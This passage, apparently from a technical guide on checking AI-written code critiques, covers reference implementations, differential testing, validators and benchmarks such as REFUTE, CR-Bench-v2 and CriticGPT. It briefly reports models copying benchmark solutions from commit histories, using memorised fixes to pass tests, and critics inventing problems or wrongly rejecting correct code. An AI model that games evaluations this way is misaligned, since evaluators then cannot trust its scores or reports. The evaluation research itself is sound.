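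Another solution is to write one reference for each reasonable reading of the task, but people can overlook a reading. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) compared generated code with two references per task. In eight tasks, code that a model had written without guidance on the open choice matched neither reference. In five of these, a reference differed from the code in an unrelated detail, such as the type of error it raised or a default value, and the researchers repaired the reference. They removed the other three tasks because the generated programs took an approach that neither reference covered.

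*BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict rule to keep a reference's choices from becoming requirements. Models in this benchmark build web services from a written contract, made up of a specification and a formal description of the service's requests and responses. Every test has to follow from this contract, and the reference implementation's behaviour does not count as support. For example, some services return an error when a client deletes something that does not exist, while others report success. If the contract doesn't specify which, a test may not require either.

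To add tests under this rule, Guo and colleagues used three AI agents. The first proposed a test and ran it on the current reference. If the reference failed, the second decided whether the contract stated or necessarily implied the expected behaviour. If it did, the third repaired the reference, which then had to pass the new test and all earlier ones. This procedure can correct a faulty reference, whereas TestJack would discard the test.

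The reviewing agent rejected 113 proposed tests, most often because they read too much into the contract, made unsupported demands or depended on gaps in it. Guo and colleagues admitted 640 others, which raised the number of tests by less than 9% but cut the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed from 55.4% to 28.6%. The rule evidently allowed demanding tests, though applying it still relies on a model's judgement of what the contract implies.

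### Claim 3 with a second reference

Claim 3, about intervals that only touch, is undecided because the specification does not cover them. A checker who relied on the first reference might still refute it, since that function turns `[[1, 4], [4, 6]]` into `[[1, 6]]`, just as the reviewed code does. Suppose that another programmer then writes a slower solution, which compares each interval with all the merged intervals so far:

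```python
def merge_slow(intervals):
    out = []
    for start, end in intervals:
        apart = []
        for s, e in out:
            if s < end and start < e:
                start, end = min(s, start), max(e, end)
            else:
                apart.append([s, e])
        out = apart + [[start, end]]
    return sorted(out)
```

This function also gives `[[1, 10]]` for the input in claim 1, so it confirms that the reviewed code has a bug. But it uses `<` where the first reference uses `<=`, so it leaves `[[1, 4], [4, 6]]` unchanged. A checker with only this reference might therefore reach the opposite verdict on claim 3 and confirm it.

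Under BackendForge's rule, neither result for `[[1, 4], [4, 6]]` could become a test. One more sentence in the specification would settle the claim. If intervals include both endpoints and overlap whenever they share a point, the function must merge these two, and the claim is false. If an interval excludes its end, as when one meeting ends at four and another starts at four, the two do not overlap, and the claim is true.

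The solution path from the first section opens a new interval when the next start is "greater than" the largest end so far, which implies merging. That doesn't settle the claim either, because the path only describes how one solution works. If the same person wrote the path and the first reference, their agreement adds no evidence.

Yao and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a task for Textual, a library for text-based interfaces. The task introduces a flag that shows whether a window is following the newest entries, but does not define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. If scrolling is off and the window is at the end, either value fits the description. The reference sets the flag to false, while all 30 audited solutions set it to true.

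To detect such cases, they count how many models skip a requirement. If the description doesn't state the requirement and more than half of the models skip it, they treat it as ambiguous and don't penalize a patch for skipping it. By this measure, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks contain an ambiguous requirement. They acknowledge that models may skip a requirement despite understanding it, or may misread it in the same way. A similar count for claim 3 would show which treatment of touching intervals is more popular, but the specification still wouldn't define which is correct.

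### Solutions the reviewer has already seen

If a reference is public, the reviewing model may have seen it in training. OpenAI tested for this on SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks and their reference fixes. Given part of a task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact change to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. GPT-5 had access to the fixes and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

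Remembered details can also help a model pass unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly request. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

A model can recall a critique in the same way. If it remembers a fix, it can name the bug without analysing the code. The claim is still true and should be marked "confirmed", but it is weak evidence of how well the model would review unpublished code. Memory could also cause false alarms, for example if the model reports a famous bug in a version that no longer has it.

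Models can also find the answer during the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Anyone who gives a reviewer a whole repository should therefore remove all commits made after the reviewed version.

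Liu and colleagues tested two controls for recall. In one task, agents had to rebuild a deleted module of a scientific package. Similarity between the rebuilt and original lines ranged from 0.51 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. The closest version, by Claude Sonnet 5, reproduced internal variable names. After the researchers renamed the package's functions, classes and files, similarity fell to between 0.03 and 0.44, but no model passed less often. This suggests that the models did not need to recall the exact text, although they may already have known the method.

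The other control used repositories created after the models' training data ended. Claude Fable 5.1 passed eight of nine runs on these, while the results for weaker models were too few to interpret.

A checker can also test a critique by changing the names in the reviewed code and asking the model for another critique. If the model no longer finds the bug, it may have relied on memory the first time, or it may have needed the original names to understand the code.

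### Accepting a reference

Four steps will expose many of these problems before a checker relies on a reference.

1. Run the reference on its own tests, and include a few results that a person has worked out by hand. Then run the same tests on a program with a deliberate bug to make sure that at least one fails. For the merge task, `[[1, 10], [2, 3]]` separates the reference from the reviewed code, while `[[1, 4], [3, 6], [8, 9]]` does not.

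2. Compare the reference with a second solution by someone who has not seen the first. Two model-written solutions may not be independent, since both can come from the same published code. A majority does not settle a disagreement either. In one case studied by Liu and colleagues, three models agreed against the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another, four models agreed against a reference that was right, because the program that prepared the data and the one that graded the answers measured the area of a shape differently.

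3. Trace each disagreement to the specification. If it requires one of the results, correct the program that gives the other. If the input is not permitted, ignore the difference. An empty list, for example, crashes the first reference but not `merge_slow`. If the specification allows both results, accept both. If it is unclear which it requires, leave any claim that depends on the answer undecided.

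4. Record when the reference, the bug report and any fix became public, together with the date at which the reviewing model's training data ends. If any of them is older than that date, the model may have recalled a correct claim. A later date makes this less likely, but the reviewed code may still resemble something older.

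## Running the reviewed code and the reference on the same input

*Differential testing* means running two programs on the same inputs and looking for differences in what they do. Once a checker trusts a reference implementation, this is the most direct way to check a claim that the reviewed code gives a wrong result. Let *A* be the reviewed code and *A\** the reference, and let *A(x)* be the result of the reviewed code on input *x*. Then *x* is a witness input if:

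- *x* is valid, meaning that the specification permits it
- *A(x)* ≠ *A\*(x)*

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition to test how well models find witness inputs. The condition works only if the reference is right on *x* and no other result is acceptable. If other results are acceptable, an output checker has to reject *A(x)* for *x* to count as a witness.

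### Checking a claim that names an input

1. Take the exact input from the critique. If the critique supplies a program that generates the input, run that program and save what it prints.
2. Check that the specification permits the input.
3. Run the two programs separately, each on a fresh copy of the input and under the same time and memory limits. Record crashes and timeouts as results.
4. Compare the results, using an output checker if more than one is acceptable.
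5. Shrink the input for as long as the failure persists.
6. Check that the failure is the one the critique describes.

The second step is needed even when the two results clearly differ, because many apparent failures come from invalid inputs. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had coding agents write test inputs for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, and used them to test programs that the site had accepted. They certified 906 of these programs as buggy. They dropped another 1,094 because every input that had made them fail was invalid. For example, if a problem promises a graph without cycles, failing on a graph with a cycle doesn't show that a solution is wrong.

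A *validator* is a program that decides whether an input is permitted. In the AtCoder study, a language model wrote each validator from the problem statement alone. Xie and colleagues point out that an overly strict validator could only make them miss buggy programs, while a lenient one could make them label correct ones as buggy. When checking critiques, however, an overly strict validator may also lead the checker to reject a true claim because it wrongly rules out the claim's input.

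It is best to test a validator both on invalid inputs that it should reject, such as a list above the maximum size, and on unusual valid inputs that it should accept, such as a list with one element. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this, and tests output checkers similarly, with wrong outputs that look right and right outputs that differ from the reference's. Experts had to write or repair these tools by hand in fewer than 5% of cases, typically because the check was itself a hard problem, such as confirming that a graph has a route that visits every point exactly once.

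Most contest problems don't need a special output checker. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), and comparing outputs directly was enough for 33 of them. One of the other six requires a sequence of keystrokes that produces a given text. Its output checker simulates the keystrokes and compares the resulting text with the target.

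Shrinking a failing input makes the failure easier to understand. Suppose a test of the merge function uses `[[12, 15], [3, 40], [8, 9], [50, 61]]`. The reviewed code returns `[[3, 9], [12, 15], [50, 61]]` and the reference returns `[[3, 40], [50, 61]]`. The failure persists without the first and last intervals and with smaller numbers, which leaves `[[1, 4], [2, 3]]`. Removing either of these intervals makes the failure disappear, so the bug evidently involves one interval inside another. Each smaller input must also pass the validator, since shrinking can easily produce an invalid one.

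Real witness inputs can be just as short. Deng and colleagues describe a program that had passed all the official tests for a problem about building a list of numbers under constraints. The program used zero to mean "no minimum", although zero is also a permitted minimum. A 14-byte input specifying one number with a minimum of zero made it wrongly report that no solution exists.

### Claims 1, 2, 5 and 6

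The following code is enough to check the example claims that involve running the merge function:

```python
import copy

def valid(intervals):
    return len(intervals) > 0 and all(s < e for s, e in intervals)

def run(function, intervals):
    data = copy.deepcopy(intervals)
    try:
        result = function(data)
    except Exception as error:
        result = type(error).__name__
    return result, data
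```

The `run` function gives each program its own copy of the list and returns both the result and the list's state after the call. Unfamiliar code should run in a separate process with restricted access to the machine. The specification doesn't state whether an interval may start and end at the same point. This validator excludes such intervals, so a claim about them would remain undecided.

| Claim | Input | Reviewed code | Reference | Verdict |
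|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `[[1, 10], [2, 3]]` yields `[[1, 3]]` | `[[1, 10], [2, 3]]` | `[[1, 3]]` | `[[1, 10]]` | Confirmed |
| 2. An empty list crashes it | `[]` | `IndexError` | `IndexError` | Refuted as a bug report, because the input is not permitted |
| 5. It changes the caller's list | `[[3, 6], [1, 4]]` | `[[1, 6]]`, list changed | `[[1, 6]]`, list unchanged | Confirmed |
| 6. It fails on unsorted input | `[[2, 3], [1, 10]]` | `[[1, 3]]` | `[[1, 10]]` | Refuted, because order is not the cause |

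Without a validator, the verdict on claim 2 would depend on the choice of reference, because the first reference also crashes on an empty list and `merge_slow` does not.

Checking claim 5 requires giving each function its own copy of the list. If a checker passed the same list to both functions, starting with the reviewed code, the reference would receive it already sorted, and the list would look the same after both calls.

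Claim 6 shows why the last step of the procedure is necessary. The input in the table is a witness input, but the reviewed code also fails on the same intervals in sorted order, and it gives the right result on the unsorted list `[[8, 9], [3, 6], [1, 4]]`. The failure therefore supports claim 1 but not claim 6.

A real critique can also explain a bug correctly but supply an input that fails to break the program, or supply an input that breaks it but explain the bug wrongly. Deng and colleagues trained a reviewer called Arbiter, which returns a verdict on a program, an explanation of any bug and a program that generates an input meant to expose it. Three competitive programmers audited 400 of its explanations. When Arbiter had supplied an input, that input broke the program for 71.6% of the correct explanations and 10.3% of the incorrect or vacuous ones. The gap is partly a result of the audit's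 rules. If a program had passed the official tests, the auditors counted a claimed bug as correct only when a valid input exposed it.

### Finding an input when the critique names none

Random inputs take the least effort to try. Suppose each test of the merge function draws four different numbers and splits them at random into two intervals. The smallest number is equally likely to be paired with any of the other three. If it is paired with the second smallest, the intervals are separate; if with the third smallest, they partly overlap; and if with the largest, one interval lies inside the other. Only the last arrangement exposes the bug, so each test has a one in three chance of finding it. Ten tests have a (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.7%, chance of all missing it.

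Another option is to try every small input. Whole-number endpoints from 1 to 4 give six intervals and 42 lists of one or two intervals. Two of these lists, `[[1, 4], [2, 3]]` and its reverse, expose the bug.

Boundary cases are inputs at the edges of what the specification permits. The test generators in *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of contest problems, have modes for the smallest and largest sizes, boundary values, many duplicates and degenerate structures. Each generator has a machine-checked proof that it produces only valid inputs. For the merge function, useful boundary cases would include a single interval, several identical intervals, two with the same start, and an interval that contains all the others.

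A language model can also turn a vague claim into a specific input. In *Solvita* (2026), one model writes a report on a suspected bug and another writes a program that prints a single valid input designed to trigger it. Shi and colleagues also ask for a program, because a program can produce an input too long for a model to write out, such as one with 100,000 elements. If the input breaks the code, the checker still has to compare the failure with the original claim, since the input may have triggered a different bug.

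Xie and colleagues compared random inputs with inputs written by language-model agents on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, using at most 50 inputs per problem. The agents saw the problem statement and one reference solution, but not the programs under test. Their inputs exposed 91.9% to 93.2% of the wrong programs, compared with 93.6% for the official tests and about 83% for random inputs. On another set of known bugs, a single random input exposed about twice as many as a single agent-written one. But after many inputs, each further agent-written input exposed nearly six times as many new bugs as a further random one. This suggests starting with random inputs and turning to a model once those stop exposing new bugs.

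Letting the model run its own inputs helps. On 19 recent Codeforces problems, an agent that used DeepSeek V4 Pro exposed 90.3% of 62 buggy programs with 50 inputs per problem. A single call to the same model, which could not run anything, exposed 66.5% on average. Xie and colleagues note that the single call gets no signal about whether its inputs are valid. They did not give the two methods equal computation, so some of the difference may come from the agent's extra work.

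### What tests that find nothing show

Suppose that the reviewed code fails on a share *p* of inputs drawn from some distribution. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 tests find no difference, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 tests.

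The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the distribution that produced the tests. Sinha and colleagues found 21 contest programs deliberately written to fail when a particular, unlikely number appeared in the input. If that number is one of a billion equally likely values and each test contains one value, 3,000 tests have a 0.0003% chance of including it, but anyone who knows the number can make the program fail with a single test.

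The tests also have to be independent. A thousand slight variations of one input are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate draws. The bound does not apply to inputs an agent chose for their variety, though such inputs may reveal more bugs than random ones.

Finding no mismatch between the reviewed code and the reference is more informative when the test inputs are of the kind that supposedly causes the failure. If the critique is that the code fails when two intervals have the same start, every test list should contain such a pair. One matching result then disproves the claim that all such lists fail, but even 3,000 matches leave open whether at least one does.

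A bounded model checker examines all executions of a program up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) uses one to look for violations of a specification. It treats a violation as a refutation but a clean run only as an abstention, which is sensible because a bug may need more repetitions than the limit allows.

### REFUTE and the models of early 2025

Sinha and colleagues published REFUTE, a benchmark for finding witness inputs, in February 2025. It contains 324 wrong programs from Codeforces contests held between January 2024 and January 2025, each for a different problem. For each program, the model receives the problem statement and the wrong code, and has to write a script that prints an input within one minute. A validator checks the input, and the researchers then run the wrong program and the official solution on it and compare the outputs.

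They selected the programs so that random search would be ineffective. They started with 647 problems and removed 152 that were interactive or had several correct outputs, along with 92 easy ones. For each of the remaining 403, they picked one submission with a wrong answer. They preferred submissions that had passed all the organizers' tests before another person found an input that broke them, followed by those that had passed the most tests.

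Next, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a random input generator for each problem without showing it the wrong program. Within a minute of running, these generators broke 58 of the 403 programs (14%). The researchers removed those 58 and the 21 programs with deliberate traps, which left 324.

The best result without access to the correct solution was 8.9%, from OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. The researchers estimated from the model's Codeforces rating and the problems' ratings that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems. Letting the models run code up to ten times before answering didn't consistently help. It raised DeepSeek-R1 from 5.8% to 8.6% but lowered o3-mini from 8.6% to 6.8%.

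Adding the correct solution to the basic prompt also made little difference. With it, o3-mini's success rate rose from 8.6% to 9.3% (two more programs), while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 5.8% to 4.6%.

Running the correct solution helped much more. In another experiment, models wrote a random input generator tailored to the wrong program and searched for an input on which that program and a second one disagreed. When the models had to write the second program themselves, as a slow but simple solution, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each succeeded on 4.0% of the programs. When they used the official solution instead, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 15.1% and DeepSeek-R1 on 9.9%. Sinha and colleagues give no such figure for o3-mini.

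The main obstacle in the searches without the official solution was the model's own wrong code. On average, 35% of the attempts ended with a false witness input. In 86% of these cases, the model's simple solution was wrong, and in the rest the input was invalid. A difference between the reviewed code and the reviewer's own solution therefore does not by itself show which of the two is wrong.

The low success rates apply to programs chosen to be difficult. Random search alone would have found failing inputs for many of the programs the filters removed, so models would presumably have done better on an ordinary sample of wrong code.

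### Results from 2026

Newer models are much better at finding witness inputs. Shi and colleagues tested several on wrong programs that had passed a weak set of tests but failed the official one. DeepSeek V3.2 found a witness input for 64.8% of the programs, GPT-5-Mini for 51.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash for 35.7%. With its reasoning mode turned off, DeepSeek V3.2 found one for 23.8%. The models could refine an input over up to five rounds, so part of the improvement over REFUTE may come from this procedure.

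*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that REFUTE has too few subtle bugs, since only 42 of its programs had passed all the standard tests. Its benchmark, UOJ-Bench, comes from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site where users can submit inputs to break each other's accepted programs. The hard part consists of programs broken in this way. No model found a witness input for more than half of them in one attempt, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the strongest overall. Many attempts raised success above 90%, but Xu and colleagues consider the cost impractical for routine use.

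Deng and colleagues later used the same hard programs to test GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They didn't tell the models that the programs were wrong, which should make the task harder, but both models did better than those in the earlier study.

| Study | Wrong programs tested | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, February 2025 | 324 from Codeforces, selected to resist random search | 8.9% | o3-mini (high) |
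| Shi and colleagues, February 2026 | Programs that passed weak tests but failed the official ones | 64.8% | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, June 2026 | The hard part of UOJ-Bench | Below 50% in one attempt | Gemini 3 Pro Preview strongest overall |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | The same hard programs | 77.0% in one attempt | GPT-5.5 |

Only the last two rows are comparable. Of all the wrong programs Deng and colleagues tested, including easier ones, GPT-5.5 found witness inputs for 81.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 for 75.7%. Neither model could run code. The text they generated cost an average of $0.29 and $1.13 per program, respectively.

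These inputs still need checking, because about one in eight of GPT-5.5's valid inputs for the hard UOJ-Bench programs failed to break the program. The models also still rejected correct code. On the harder USACO problems, GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of the correct programs and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected about a third.

Models can also find bugs that nobody has recorded. Xu and colleagues collected 5,060 programs with full marks and no known failing input, mostly for problems where users had often found inputs that broke accepted programs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, found errors in over 10% of them after many attempts. A reference implementation chosen only because it passed a site's tests may therefore contain an undiscovered bug.

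### What comparing outputs misses

Two programs can return the same results even if one is far too slow. Deng and colleagues describe a USACO program that passed all the official tests but contained an unnecessary loop. The number of repetitions was the square of the number of cows in the largest group of identical cows. Arbiter compared the program with a simple solution on thousands of random inputs and found no wrong answers. It then identified the loop and tested an input with all 200,000 cows in one group. The loop needed 40 billion repetitions, and the program exceeded the time limit.

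A checker should try inputs of the largest permitted size, including inputs designed to expose the suspected weakness, and measure the running time. Whether the code is too slow depends on the time limit in the specification. Xie and colleagues didn't count any timeouts as bugs, because they couldn't determine which slow solutions the problem setters had meant to allow.

Bugs that depend on the order in which threads run, like the deadlock described earlier, may not appear in every run. If any run gives a result the specification forbids, the bug is real, even if the next hundred runs succeed. Repeated runs on the same idle machine may execute the threads in nearly the same order each time, so tools that deliberately vary the order are more likely to expose such a bug.

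Random numbers cause a similar problem. Giving both programs the same seed, the starting value for their random numbers, doesn't help much if they use the numbers in a different order. If a program shuffles a list, an output checker can confirm that each result contains the right elements, but checking a claim that some orders are too common requires comparing their frequencies over many runs. The benchmarks provide little evidence about such claims. Xu and colleagues excluded failures that depended on randomness, and Xie and colleagues set aside seven that they couldn't reproduce.

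Computers round most fractions, so two correct programs can give slightly different results. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives `0.30000000000000004`. Xie and colleagues removed 24 apparent bugs that were only rounding differences. The specification should set a limit on acceptable error. If it doesn't, a tiny difference doesn't settle whether the critique is correct, and a generous tolerance chosen by the checker could hide a real bug.

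Side effects like the one in claim 5 can cause errors even when the returned values are right. Suppose a program keeps meeting times and meeting names in two separate lists with the same order. After the program calls the reviewed merge function on the times, the two lists may no longer match. If a function stores information between calls, the test input has to be a sequence of calls, and both programs should start the sequence from the same state. Restarting them before each call would hide any bug that first appears on the second call.

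## Comparing a critique with a known bug

Large projects rarely have a second implementation to run beside the first, but most have a history of bugs that people found and fixed. A checker can use these known bugs to test a reviewer:

1. Take the version of the code that still contains the bug, without the bug report, the fix or any later commits.
2. Ask the model for a review without telling it that there is a bug.
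3. Split the critique into claims and decide whether any of them names the recorded bug.

Repeating this comparison with many known bugs gives the model's recall, the share of those bugs that it finds. The method also works for code that is hard to run and for bugs that don't appear in every run, such as a deadlock. The checker should limit the number of comments and attempts in advance, because a model that writes more has more chances to mention the bug.

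### Deciding whether a claim names the bug

A claim should count as finding the bug if it describes the same fault, in the same part of the code, with the same consequence. A record of the bug in the merge function might read: "When two intervals overlap, `out[-1][1] = end` replaces the stored end even if the stored end is larger, so the merged interval can end too early."

The table compares four possible comments with this record.

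| Comment | Fault | Place | Consequence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "`out[-1][1] = end` can discard a larger end, which cuts the merged interval short" | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| "`[[1, 10], [2, 3]]` yields `[[1, 3]]`" (claim 1) | Not stated | Not stated | Same | Yes, after a test |
| "The loop compares each interval only with the last one in `out`, so some overlapping intervals stay separate" | Different | Different | Related | No |
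| "`out[-1][1] = end` overwrites the caller's intervals" | Different | Same | Different | No |

Claim 1 doesn't state a fault or a location, but these omissions don't make it wrong. To find out whether the recorded bug causes this failure, the checker can apply the reference fix and rerun the input. With `max(out[-1][1], end)` in place, the function returns the correct output, `[[1, 10]]`, so claim 1 counts as a match.

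The comment about comparing only with the last interval comes close to the known bug but does not match it. It describes a real symptom, since `[[1, 10], [2, 3], [4, 5]]` yields `[[1, 3], [4, 5]]` although `[4, 5]` lies inside `[1, 10]`. This happens because the reviewed code shortens `[1, 10]` to `[1, 3]` before it reaches `[4, 5]`. The reference also compares only with the last interval, and a programmer who followed the comment and compared each interval with everything in `out` would get the same wrong result. If the comment had also given the input and its output, that would be a separate claim, and it would match for the same reason as claim 1.

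The comment about the caller's intervals points to the right line but is false, because `out` contains copies. A checker who matched comments by line number alone would accept it.

Published matching rules are often looser than this one. In CR-Bench-v2, Pereira and colleagues use a language model for matching, and their main prompt accepts any comment that relates to the same issue as the recorded bug. The near miss could pass under that rule. Reports of recall should therefore state the matching rule used.

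### Inserted bugs and CriticGPT

Researchers can obtain known bugs by paying people to create them. In their 2024 work on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

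The researchers also collected naturally occurring bugs from ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated poorly because of a clear problem. These bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and, unsurprisingly, easier to find, since a person had already found each one.

Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it named the recorded bug, missed a serious problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem. They agreed most often on whether a critique named the recorded bug.

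A recorded bug also seemed to help raters agree on which of two critiques was better overall. Agreement was low on ordinary, poorly rated answers with no recorded bug, and much higher on code with an inserted bug. The two sets contained different code, so the record may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. They trained a second model to predict the contractors' ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques with high predicted ratings. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, which the researchers attribute to lower agreement among raters.

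On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to other contractors' critiques in 63% of comparisons. On inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. The contractors who wrote critiques had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, yet they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did. The researchers think this is mainly because the contractors wrote shorter critiques and sometimes did not know the relevant libraries.

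The preference figures measure how good a critique seemed overall, so a preferred critique could still contain false claims. CriticGPT's critiques contained invented problems and nitpicks much more often than human critiques did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results had fewer of both than the unedited versions, but still more than critiques written by people alone.

In one published example, a critique mixes good and bad claims. The task was to open a file only if it was inside the directory `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass. It also warned that opening files only for reading "could create unintended vulnerabilities". If the path check were the known bug, the critique would get full credit for matching it, despite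 the dubious warning.

Longer critiques caught more bugs and also invented more. McAleese and colleagues used this to control the balance between the two. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

*r* + *λh*

where *r* is the predicted rating, *h* is the number of code passages the critique comments on, and *λ* is a bonus for each passage. Raising *λ* favours longer critiques, which find more real problems and contain more spurious ones. This means that one model can have a higher recall than another simply because it writes more, so a comparison should also report the number of comments or false alarms.

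Results on inserted bugs may also overstate how well a critic does on natural ones. Before the researchers added the search over candidates, CriticGPT had learned to omit kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones.

### Critiques that did not help people choose

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people make correct decisions. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult contest problems until they had pairs in which one passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to choose the one that passed, without running code.

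The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the comparison was lopsided, since they sampled many solutions to each problem but only one critique of each solution. The critic was also an early version that did not search over candidates.

A critic can therefore be good at finding bugs that people insert and still be of little use on hard problems. It probably also mattered that the contractors couldn't run code, because a single input that made the program fail would have shown it was wrong. Tests by Deng and colleagues showed that critics have since improved considerably on contest code.

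### CR-Bench-v2 and bugs that passed review

Historical bugs are less artificial than inserted ones, but someone has to find the change that introduced each bug. To find these changes for CR-Bench-v2, Pereira and colleagues started with issues and fixes from SWE-bench. They first used Claude Opus 4.5 to remove issues that a more careful review could not have prevented. They then traced the lines altered by each fix using `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line. They kept an issue only if the trace led to exactly one pull request, which became the code to review.

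This reduced the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to 174, of which 63 come from the web framework Django. Claude also wrote a description of each bug, based on the issue and the fix, for use in matching.

Tracing can identify the wrong change, because the last commit to touch a line may only have reformatted it. This may have happened with one of the published examples, a crash when Django deletes a database index. An AI reviewer's comment suggests that the pull request identified as the source mainly replaced older Python syntax. If the bug predates that pull request, a reviewer who looked only at the changes had little chance of finding it.

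The two best systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with Reflexion, found about 33% of the known bugs. In Reflexion, the model criticizes and revises its own review. Without this step, the same models found 28.9% and 23.4% of the known bugs. With it, they found 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs, compared with 27% and 26% of the medium-severity ones. None of these systems could run code or look beyond the changes in the pull request, so the models may be able to find more bugs with better tools.

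These figures are averages over three judging models, which differed in their results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that GPT-5-mini with Reflexion found 28.2% of the bugs, while GPT-5.4 judged that it found 37.4%. Sampling error adds about seven points of uncertainty in either direction because there are only 174 bugs.

Gemini Code Assist's scores of 8.1% for finding known bugs and 78.0% for useful comments are averages over the same three judges. The judges disagreed far more about usefulness than about matches with known bugs. Their scores ranged from 58.1% to 98.1% for useful comments and from 7.5% to 8.6% for known bugs found.

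The evaluation prompt explains some of this disagreement. It gives the judge the bug description, the comment and the names of the files changed in the fix, but not the code. The judge can often recognize the known bug from this, but it can't reliably tell whether a comment about something else is true. The main prompt also tells the judge to reject a comment only if it is really annoying or unhelpful. When Pereira and colleagues tried other wordings, GPT-5.4's usefulness score for the same set of GPT-5.2 comments fell from 99.1% to 35.4%. The 78.0% is therefore poor evidence that Gemini Code Assist's comments are correct.

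### SWR-Bench and changes that reviewers requested

Some benchmarks use problems that human reviewers caught before the code was merged. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 pull requests from the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each discussion three times and listed the changes that resulted from the review. The researchers kept only pull requests for which all three lists agreed, and people then checked the results.

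Reviewers had prompted at least one substantial change in half of the final set, with an average of 1.9 recorded changes per pull request. The other half had no recorded changes. To make this "clean" half more reliable, the researchers removed pull requests they could link to later bug fixes.

Zeng and colleagues counted a recorded change as found if at least one comment in the AI review identified the same issue, and counted every comment that matched no recorded change as a false positive. GPT-5 with PR-Review, an open-source review tool, had the highest recall. It found 35.9% of all recorded changes and 65.0% of those that affected what the code does.

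GPT-5's 65.0% on SWR-Bench is about twice the best rate on CR-Bench-v2, even though that rate came from the newer GPT-5.2 and the benchmarks share some projects. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks use different matching rules and different kinds of change. Human reviewers had caught the problems in SWR-Bench but missed the bugs in CR-Bench-v2, and a model may well do better on problems that people also notice. A test of whether an AI reviewer would add to human review should therefore use bugs that human reviewers missed.

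Recall fell sharply when a pull request had several recorded changes. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PR-Review found 38.4% of the recorded changes in pull requests that had only one, but 8.9% in those that had five or more. It wrote only 1.3 comments per pull request on average, so it was unlikely to cover five separate problems.

The results also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran the same model five times, only 27 recorded changes appeared in all five reviews. Combining ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash into a single review raised recall from 13.9% to 30.4%, while precision stayed at about 17%. A single critique that misses a bug is therefore weak evidence that the model can't find it.

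### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A test can confirm that code has a bug without recording what the bug is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes 648 contest programs, about half of them correct solutions written by people. GPT-4 inserted bugs into the rest. The researchers confirmed these bugs by running tests and kept only those that GPT-4 then failed to find. Because nobody had described the bugs, the researchers could score only whether a model called the code correct or flawed.

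For each program, GPT-4 wrote one argument that the code was correct and one that it was flawed. Programmers checked these arguments and found problems in 323 of the 648 that reached the right verdict. A score based only on verdicts would have counted all 323 as successes.

Errors in an argument are also hard to notice when its conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues tested whether experts and models could find the same problem in an argument that an earlier expert had described. Experts' descriptions matched the earlier one 59.6% of the time when the argument had reached the wrong verdict, but only 26.4% of the time when it had reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. These low rates probably reflect both missed errors and disagreement about what was wrong, since one argument can have several flaws.

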